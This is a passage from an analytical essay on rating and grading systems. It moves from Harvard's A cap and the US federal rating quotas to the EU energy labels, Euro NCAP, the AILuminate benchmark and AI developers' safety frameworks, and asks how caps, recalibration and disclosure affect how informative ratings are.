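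The debate at Harvard was partly about cooperation. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, told Harvard Magazine, in *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*, that it would discourage collaboration in some courses with group work, but called this "a price worth paying". Richard Thomas, a classicist who opposed it, feared "cut-throat competition" in classes of 20 or fewer. But at least 40 per cent of students in those classes can get an A, so competition should be fiercer in big lectures. In a student survey that February, 85 per cent of respondents rejected the cap.

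Nobody can yet say whether Harvard's cap works. The college will review it after three years, but a smaller share of A's will show only that instructors complied. A better test would be whether grades predict later results, such as marks in follow-on courses, more accurately than they did before 2027.

### Caps on federal ratings

The US government used to forbid forced distributions of staff ratings, but the Office of Personnel Management lifted the ban for senior executives in October 2025 and for ordinary staff in August 2026. For the 2026 fiscal year, no more than 30 per cent of executives may get one of the top two ratings. In 2023, about 96 per cent did. *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (Kupor, 2025) sets out the executive cap, which applies to agencies with at least five career executives and excludes noncareer appointees.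 The President may waive it.

For other staff, the limit on the top two ratings is 40 per cent. OPM called it "a ceiling, not a target" and said that a smaller group of high performers should mean bigger bonuses, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026), published on 25 September. The appraisal year had ended on 20 September, which was also OPM's deadline for agencies to set up reviews of their ratings, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle*. The cap therefore came too late to influence how people worked that year and could only change the ratings they received.

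In 2024, about 64 per cent of ordinary staff on the five-level scale got one of the top two ratings. If managers would otherwise have given the same ratings in 2026, about 38 per cent of those employees have to get a lower rating, as do 69 per cent of highly rated executives.

The caps may not spread the ratings out. In 2024 ordinary staff on the five-level scale fell into three large groups, with an entropy of about 1.57 bits. If everyone who loses a high rating gets a 3 and the few low ratings stay as they were, nearly 60 per cent of staff will have a 3, and entropy will be at most 1.41 bits. A high rating will be more of a distinction, but a 3 will be less informative about an employee than it was. The new ratings could still be more useful overall if managers had been giving out 4s and 5s almost at random.

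The caps also don't help identify poor performers. OPM limits only the top two levels, and its new rules for ordinary staff abolish Level 2, so managers will have fewer ways to signal that someone is struggling.

Ratings at OPM itself started falling before any cap applied, which Kupor called notable. The share of its senior executives rated 5 fell from 63.1 per cent in 2024 to 21.2 per cent in 2025, and 15.1 per cent got a 2, which none had received the year before. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 19 and 33 executives, so a few arrivals and departures could explain some of the change. Still, as at Princeton and Harvard, raters seem to have become stricter once it was clear that others were monitoring their ratings.

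### The government's case and the objections

OPM argues that agencies need caps because managers inflate ratings to avoid confrontation, or because their own superiors don't support them. A private company can judge from its profits when it is rewarding the wrong people, but the government can't. OPM also points to similar systems in the British, German, Portuguese and Indonesian civil services, and to a 2024 literature review by Wijayanti and colleagues, from which it concludes that forced distribution can improve performance "when implemented with appropriate oversight". Oversight matters because the laboratory results depended strongly on what workers could do to each other.

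The government's best point is that a cap doesn't require anyone to fail. Kupor's *(Not) Managing Performance* calls a 3 "a great score", and OPM's *Bad Management* replies to critics that there is no shame in doing good work. Staff may find this hard to believe when most of the reward money goes to people with higher ratings. Agencies are to give 60 per cent of executives' performance rewards to those with the top two ratings. If those executives make up 30 per cent of the total, they will each get, on average, 3.5 times as much as other executives.

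A labour organisation told OPM that forced distribution discourages risk-taking and collaboration, which agencies depend on for sharing data and planning ahead. OPM replied that executives' ratings also depend on how well their organisation does, so nobody can earn a high one alone. This only partly answers the objection, because two executives who made the same project succeed may still be competing for one high rating.

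The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, objects that the rules rate staff against one another. Several agencies had similar worries. NASA warned that an inflexible distribution might stop supervisors from giving accurate ratings, according to FEDmanager's *Agencies Push Back on OPM Plan to Cap Top Performance Ratings*. The Social Security Administration supported forced distributions but disliked other parts of the plan.

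OPM tries to answer the complaint about accuracy by applying the cap last. Managers first rate people on their work, then panels compare the ratings across teams, and finally the agency checks the total against the cap. OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) says that the panels should judge evidence and not re-rate everyone. But if half of an agency's staff still earn a high rating, a tenth of the staff must lose it to meet a 40 per cent cap.

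Those employees will find it harder to object because the final rules, which Kupor summarises in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (2026), ended grievances over ratings. A manager who has to take high ratings away from several people may choose those least able to cause trouble, and a grievance was one way to expose that.

In October 2026, *‘It’s The Price is Right’* (Wagner, 2026) reported a whistleblower's claim that US Citizenship and Immigration Services had lowered staff ratings to fit a forced distribution. This is one person's account of the 2025 appraisals, which took place months before the ban ended, so it doesn't show an effect of the 40 per cent cap. The National Park Service had also ordered changes to staff ratings, which a lawyer quoted in PEER's *Park Service orders changes to staff ratings, a move experts call illegal* said appeared to break the old rules.

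*IRS says it needs top performers* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a division of the tax agency that had moved staff around to clear backlogs warned them against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if they got lower ratings. The warning shows that the division's managers feared these staff would work less. Comparing the division's output before and after the ratings would help show whether any of them did.

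### Why a quota misfits small teams

Suppose 20 per cent of all employees are excellent, and that a manager has a random team of five. One excellent member is the average, but the chance of having exactly one is only

5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

A quota of exactly one top mark is therefore wrong for 59 per cent of teams. In 33 per cent of teams nobody is excellent, so the mark goes to someone who doesn't deserve it. In the other 26 per cent, at least two people are excellent but only one can get it. Even if every manager judges perfectly, a third of all excellent employees miss out on the top mark.

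If each manager can give at most one top mark, managers with no excellent employees can leave it unused, so nobody gets it undeservedly. But the same third of excellent employees still miss out.

Larger groups reduce the problem because chance differences between them are proportionally smaller.

| People sharing one quota of 20% | Excellent people who miss the top mark |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 25 | 16% |
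| 100 | 8% |

OPM seems to have understood this. Its caps apply to an agency as a whole, so individual offices may go over or under. It recommends reviewing groups of 25 to 100 employees in a single session. It also allows exceptions for small organisations, as long as agencies don't use them to get around the cap. The executive cap is less flexible. Thirty per cent of five executives is 1.5, so the smallest agencies it covers can give only one high rating unless they round up. If 30 per cent of executives really were excellent, 47 per cent of such agencies would have at least two.

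Pooling has a drawback too, because somebody has to compare a lawyer in one office with an accountant in another. A panel that has met neither will rely on written evidence, so the manager who writes better summaries may get more high ratings for the same work.

The table also assumes that people are assigned to teams by chance. The Treasury Department warned about small, high-performing teams with no weak members, and such teams exist because somebody chose the members carefully. If four people in a team of five are excellent, a cap of one denies three of them that rating every year. They can avoid the cap's effect by moving to a weaker team, which is the opposite of what their employer should want.

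### What a curve would do to ratings of AI developers

Forced distributions can cause the inflation they are meant to prevent. In July 2026, the AI Safety Index graded nine companies, giving Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C. If its reviewers had graded on a curve that gave A's to the top 20 per cent, rounded up from 1.8 companies to two, both would have received an A.

A 20 per cent cap on A's would have changed no grades on this scorecard, because no company came close to an A. Caps work when many grades are near the top, which isn't yet the case here.

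A curve would also have hidden the most important news in that edition, which was that scores fell for seven of the eight companies that reviewers had graded in December. Each grade would have gone to about the same share of companies both times, so readers would have seen Meta move up and xAI move down, but not that the group as a whole had done worse. A curve would also hide the improvement if all nine companies became much safer over the next two years.

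This weakness matters more when rating AI developers than when grading students. An employer choosing between two graduates mostly needs to know which is better, and can assume that either could do the job. Readers of frontier AI ratings also need to know whether even the best company is safe enough, and they can't learn that from a ranking of nine companies.

Companies graded on a curve could also lower their standards together without losing rank. The four companies that weakened or dropped promises to pause development, for example, could have kept the same ranks relative to one another. This could happen without any agreement, because there are few frontier developers and each can see what the others have dropped.

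The sabotage result suggests that grading AI companies on a curve could also discourage them from helping each other. Companies can make one another safer by sharing safety methods and warning each other about attacks, but on a curve, a company that gives a rival a useful safeguard may lose its own grade to that rival. It can protect its grade by withholding such help, even if it never sabotages anyone.

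A curve still has some advantages. If reviewers slowly become more generous to everyone, absolute grades rise but the order of the companies doesn't change, so that kind of drift doesn't affect a ranking. A curve could also put pressure on companies that aim for the middle, as some large developers may do in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. And finishing last may embarrass a company more than getting a D that several others also received.

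But those benefits don't require a forced distribution. Anyone can rank the nine companies from the index's published scores, but couldn't recover those scores from grades on a curve. Ranking also exaggerates small differences. Reviewers with little evidence gave DeepSeek very different scores from one edition to the next, and a curve could turn a change like that into a shift of two or three grades.

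A quota on certificates would do more harm than good. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 AI systems are safe. A certifier that could pass only 40 per cent of the 1,000 would have to refuse at least 500 safe systems. Their makers would learn that being safe isn't enough to earn a certificate, and buyers couldn't infer much from a refusal.

### Where a cap could still help

A cap makes more sense when there are many cases and something scarce to hand out. Suppose a foundation receives 500 applications for AI safety research grants and can fund 100. Ten reviewers each read 50 and may recommend at most ten. The cap stops a generous reviewer from winning more grants for the applications they happen to be assigned.

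If applications are assigned to reviewers at random and 20 per cent are excellent, about 11 per cent of the excellent ones will still miss out because their reviewer received more than ten of them. The foundation could reduce this by letting each reviewer name two or three extra applications for a second reader. Rejected applicants have lost a competition for limited money, so nobody needs to call their work poor.

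Marketplaces for AI agents are another candidate. If thousands of agents offer the same service and nearly all have high scores, a badge for the top 10 per cent would help customers choose. The group is large enough for the quota to fit reasonably well, and most operators don't know one another, so they have few chances to sabotage a particular rival.

But the badge would be harmful on today's blockchain registry, where ratings are very cheap to fake and a scarce badge would make faking them more worthwhile. A marketplace would first have to count only feedback from customers who had paid for a task. It should also require every agent to meet a minimum standard before competing for the badge, because if half of the agents leak their customers' data, an agent in the top tenth may do so too.

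The same idea can work at the bottom of the scale. A regulator with enough staff to inspect 50 of 1,000 deployed agents could have its analysts pick the 5 per cent that worry them most. This is a forced distribution, but the analysts gain nothing by being lenient, and the number of inspectors sets the limit. The regulator would only have to avoid telling the public that the other 950 were safe.

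## Can raising the standard or changing what is published work better?

Raising the standard for top grades can make ratings informative again, but the effect can wear off within a few years and depends heavily on who controls the standard. AI developers control their own standards, and four of them have recently lowered theirs. Publishing more about ratings helps if the information reaches people who want the ratings to be accurate, but at Cornell University it helped students find easy courses.

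Recalibration means raising the requirements for each grade until the top grades distinguish between cases again. Unlike a quota, it gives the top grade to everyone who meets the new requirements.

### The EU's energy labels

The EU's energy labels originally graded appliances from A to G. As appliances improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ instead of making an A harder to get. The European Commission (2021) called the label partly a victim of its own success, with the classes below D almost empty. The EU's energy commissioner said that more than 90 per cent of products had an A+ or better until the end of February 2021 (EUbusiness, *EU introduces new energy labels for domestic appliances*, 2021). A shopper could easily think an A+ fridge was excellent when it was among the worst in the shop.

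On 1 March 2021 the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and screens. The European Commission (2020) had warned shoppers that an A+++ fridge could become a C without using any more electricity. The law required the Commission to set class A so high that no product was expected to reach it at first, and most models were expected to take at least ten years.

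In spring 2021, Schischke, Berwald and colleagues checked the new classes on a German price comparison website (*Energy efficiency of consumer electronics and household appliances in the European Union*, 2021).

| | Dishwashers | Washing machines | Televisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Class B | 1% | 24% | 0% |
| Most common class | E (39%) | B and D (24% each) | G (70%) |

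The reset worked for dishwashers, but the new scale was too easy for washing machines and too hard for televisions. A class E rating put a television among the most efficient on sale but a washing machine among the least efficient.

The washing machine label soon stopped discriminating. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), 90 per cent of the models in the EU's product register reached class A within six years of the 2019 review. The entropy of the classes on the German website was about 2.3 bits in 2021, but it can't exceed 0.73 bits when 90 per cent of models are in one class. This looks like a ceiling effect caused by real improvement, which the label was meant to encourage.

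The upward drift would be inflation if manufacturers were claiming energy classes their products hadn't earned. Manufacturers mostly grade their own products, and when inspectors sent 265 appliances of other kinds to laboratories, 43 per cent missed their stated energy performance by more than the rules allow. The inspectors had picked products they suspected, so the share for all appliances is probably lower. Recalibrating the scale doesn't correct false labels, which only repeat measurements can catch.

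### Who moves the bar, and how shoppers find out

If the technology is still improving, the Commission has to consider another reset when 30 per cent of the units sold are in class A, or 50 per cent are in A and B. The EU's register counts models, not sales, so even 90 per cent of models in class A doesn't prove that either threshold has been met.

A reset then takes years, because the Commission studies the market, develops tests, consults manufacturers and national experts, and publishes a draft. Even then, the European Parliament or the Council can object. The 2019 revisions took four to five years, and by June 2026 the EU had revised only six of its 15 labels. This procedure makes it hard for one manufacturer to get a standard changed quietly, but it would be far too slow for AI models.

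When a label changes, manufacturers supply both the old and new versions for four months, and shops have 14 working days to replace the old labels on display. The overlap may be a mistake, because the Commission cites an experiment by Faure, Guetlein and Schleich in which the new label made people willing to pay more for top-rated fridges than the old one did, but showing both together did not.

### Car safety stars

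Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars for European buyers, raises its requirements on a schedule. It re-examines its criteria every three years and doesn't change the tests in between. Under its *Application of Star Rating* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which the car was tested, plus two more, or between six and nine years. Manufacturers know when the next change is due, and buyers can tell whether an old rating is still valid.

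The US government's five-star programme changed more slowly. It overhauled its crash ratings for 2011 models, then left the requirements for each star largely unchanged for more than a decade. Most new cars came to earn four or five stars, which may mean that cars became safer but gives buyers little help in choosing between them.

In 2026 Euro NCAP made its biggest changes in over a decade, and in July the first two cars to face the new tests, from BMW and Zeekr, both got five stars, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). Two results are too few to show whether the new standard is too easy, especially since the makers knew the requirements in advance and the first companies to come forward were probably the best prepared.

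Manufacturers can also use advance notice to design for the test. A Euro NCAP official told Auto Express that some had tuned their driver assistance systems to do well in its tests at the expense of performance in real driving. Since 2026 Euro NCAP has been able to vary the test scenarios, so a manufacturer can know the standard but not exactly what its car will face. AI testers could similarly announce what a grade requires but keep the questions secret.

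### AILuminate's moving reference

The AILuminate safety test is designed so that its standard rises as AI improves. MLCommons, a nonprofit with many AI companies among its participants, sends each chatbot 12,000 secret prompts covering 12 hazards, and a group of AI models judges which answers are unsafe. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, define a system's score S as the percentage of its answers that are unsafe, and compare it with a reference:

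S* = S(system) / S(reference).

MLCommons bases the reference on the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which almost anyone can download. It uses the worse of their scores, so at least two such models always get a Good or better.

| Grade | Requirement | English results |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers unsafe | 0 systems |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | 4 |
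| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 8 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times | 2 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 1 |

These results, from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, have an entropy of 1.64 bits, so the grades separate the systems. But the systems date from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the grades are little use to someone choosing a chatbot now.

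Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers 2 per cent of the time, and better small models then bring this down to 1 per cent. Systems can now drop a grade without becoming less safe. One with a rate of 0.9 per cent drops from Very Good to Good, one with 2 per cent from Good to Fair, and one with 3.5 per cent from Fair to Poor.

A company could mislead customers by continuing to advertise an old grade. MLCommons therefore requires companies to state the version of the test, and to say that results from retired versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, they must also give the date they looked up the grade, and may compare it only with grades from the same version and language. But grades have no expiry date, so a company can keep using an old one until MLCommons retires that version of the test.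 In June 2026 MLCommons still listed its safety test as version 1.0.

Like grading on a curve, a relative standard can't show whether a system is safe enough. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety", but if the best small models were dangerous, a system just as dangerous would get a Good. The top of the scale would eventually need changing too, because once the reference's rate falls to 0.2 per cent, any system that qualifies for Very Good also qualifies for Excellent, making Very Good redundant.

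AILuminate's AI judge may also compress the grades. MLCommons tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, so it often flags safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less because the reference has the same error. That would be true if the error multiplied both rates by the same factor, but false alarms add to them. If a system's true rate of unsafe answers is 1 per cent and the reference's is 2, the system earns a Very Good. If the judge also flags 1 per cent of safe answers, the measured rates rise to about 2 and 3 per cent, and the grade falls to Good. A system that gave no unsafe answers would still have a measured rate of 1 per cent, which is too high for Excellent.

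Tests of general ability already change faster. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists well-known tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as "legacy" and uses newer ones in its index. This leaves room for better models to score higher, but scores from the old and new indexes can't be compared. Testers can link the two by running a few older models on both.

### When developers lower their own standards

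Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do, the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Axios took the institute's findings as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

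The companies' reasoning is partly sound. Suppose that four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If one pauses, the total risk falls only from 3.9 to 3.0 per cent, and that company bears the whole commercial cost. But if each waits for the others to pause, none will, and the risk stays at 3.9 per cent. Strict universities face the same problem.

Lowering a standard can be justified if new evidence shows that a threshold was too cautious, as the EU's scale for televisions may have been. But a developer can also change its own threshold just as a model is about to reach it, when the developer has the most to gain from the change.

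| | Who sets the standard? | When does it change? | What happens to old ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy labels | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | After a review that takes years | Shops replace the labels |
| Euro NCAP stars | Euro NCAP | Every three years | They expire after six to nine years |
| AILuminate grades | MLCommons | With a new version of the test | Companies must call them obsolete |
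| Developers' safety frameworks | The developer | Whenever it chooses | The developer decides |

An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own policy could give it a clean opinion both before and after it weakened the policy, which would hide the drop in standards. For a year after any change, auditors could also report whether the developer would have passed under the previous version. Two results might confuse shoppers, but regulators and journalists could use them to see what the change had allowed.

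### Publishing how generous each rater is

A rating scheme can keep its standard and publish how many high grades each rater gives, so readers can adjust for leniency themselves. Cornell tried this in 1998, when it began posting the median grade of every course online. It also planned to print the medians on transcripts, where employers could see whether an A came from an easy course, but put this off for years.

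Students were the first to use the course medians that Cornell put online. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman (2009), in *Grade Information and Grade Inflation*, found that more students then chose leniently graded courses, though the most able students were less drawn to them. This shift helped speed up grade inflation at Cornell. Average grades can rise this way even if no instructor becomes more generous. If half of all students take a course with an average grade of 4.0 and half take one with an average of 3.0, the overall average is 3.5. If 70 per cent take the easier course, the overall average rises to 3.7.

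Stockbrokers' ratings seem to have responded better. In 2002 US regulators made brokerages publish what share of their ratings were buy, hold and sell. Brokerages also had to publish how many of the companies in each group had recently been their investment banking clients, since a bank has a reason to praise a company that pays it. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) found that buy ratings fell from 74 per cent of all ratings in mid-2000 to 42 per cent in June 2003, while sell ratings rose from 2 to 17 per cent.

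The rule doesn't fully explain the fall in buy ratings, which began two years earlier, when share prices collapsed. But the published proportions of each rating were useful to investors. When a brokerage that seldom recommended buying upgraded a stock to a buy, the stock did better afterwards than one upgraded by a brokerage that recommended nearly everything. However, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that many brokerages went from five rating categories to three after this and related reforms, and that recommendations became less informative overall, even though more of them were sell ratings.

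Cornell's medians went to people who benefited from leniency, but not to employers, who might have discounted an easy A. The brokerages' figures went to investors, who wanted accurate advice. If AI certifiers had to publish their pass rates, both developers and buyers would see them. Suppose 80 per cent of the systems that apply to each certifier are safe. If a certifier passes 95 per cent of its applicants, at least 15 of every 95 systems it passes are unsafe, or about 16 per cent. Buyers could learn to distrust its certificates, but developers with unsafe systems would also learn where to apply. Publishing pass rates would therefore do more good if a public body assigned certifiers to developers.

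It also helps to publish who refused to take part. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers had banned benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results. Listing these systems stops readers from assuming that nobody considered them, though a refusal isn't evidence that a system is unsafe.

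### What an average hides

A rating can also mislead when it averages several scores. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, July 2026), which argues that evaluation scores are perishable claims, gives the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average of 0.79 looks respectable, even though the model often gets facts wrong.

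Gilda and Gilda propose using the lowest score, 0.41, as the default where safety is at stake. This makes sense when failure in one area spoils the others, since fluency doesn't make a false answer useful. It makes less sense for separate abilities, such as English and Spanish, where a user may need only one. They also allow any score between the average and the minimum, as long as the rater states the choice. Weighting the average and the minimum equally would give 0.60 here.

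Ranking models by their lowest score instead of their average can change the order substantially. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models on HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard, both ways across ten tests. No model was in the top five of both rankings, and one moved 21 places.

But a model's unadjusted lowest score depends heavily on how hard each test is. One of the ten tests measures translation by how closely the wording matches a human translator's, so even good translations score far below 1. Gilda and Gilda report 0.26 on this test as a typical lowest score. Ranking models by their lowest score may therefore largely rank them on translation, which isn't what someone worried about a model's worst failing wants to know.

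Using the minimum score as the rating also penalizes thorough testing, because it selects for unlucky measurement errors, much as rating shopping selects for lucky ones. If a model's true score is 0.90 in each of ten areas, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, its lowest measured score will be about 0.85 on average. A developer could improve the model's rating by testing fewer areas.

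Car safety ratings have a better solution. Before 2026, Euro NCAP set a minimum score for each area, and a car that missed one couldn't make up for it elsewhere, as The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* explains. The new scheme keeps this rule and awards up to 100 points for each of four stages, from safe driving to rescue after a crash, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Separate minimums can account for differences in difficulty, since 60 points may be easy to get in one stage and hard in another. An AI rating could likewise require a minimum score on the test for each hazard, set by people who know what a good score on that test is.

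### Ranges, versions and expiry dates

Raters should publish an error range with each grade, because a single letter can look far more certain than it is. Suppose that AILuminate finds 168 unsafe answers from a system and 120 from the reference, out of 12,000 each. The ratio is 1.4, a Good. If the failures are independent, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/168 + 1/120) ≈ 0.12,

so the 95 per cent range runs from about 1.1 to 1.8, and the true grade could be Fair. For a single hazard there are only 1,000 prompts. With 14 unsafe answers against 10, the ratio is again 1.4, but the range runs from about 0.6 to 3.1, which covers Good, Fair and Poor. Grades for single hazards could therefore mislead readers who use them to find a system's weakest area, unless the differences are large.

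A grade should also name the exact version of the system. Under AILuminate's rules, any change that affects a chatbot's answers, including new standing instructions, creates a different system, which companies have to present as untested.

An expiry date on each score would protect readers when nobody announces a change. Gilda and Gilda suggest that ratings by online crowd workers might remain valid for weeks, controlled studies for months and mathematical proofs indefinitely. An expired score would count as uncertain, not disproved. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that developers might rerun an easy test just to renew the date, so renewal should use new questions and the current standard.

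Gilda and Gilda's proposal to cap scores by type of evidence is less convincing. A score from an AI judge could never count for more than 0.70, so models scoring 0.75 and 0.95 would both count as 0.70. They base the cap partly on research into how faithfully models describe their own reasoning, which is a different skill from judging answers. Publishing the judge's measured error rate would be more informative.

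All this could fit on one line: "Version 3.2, tested on 4 May 2026. Good, possibly Fair. Below the minimum for self-harm. Valid until 4 November 2026 or the next major change." But many people would read only the grade. In the European Commission's survey of more than 20,000 recent buyers, 62 per cent had used the main energy information at the top of the label, and 37 per cent had used the symbols lower down. A system that falls below the minimum for self-harm therefore shouldn't be able to get a Good.
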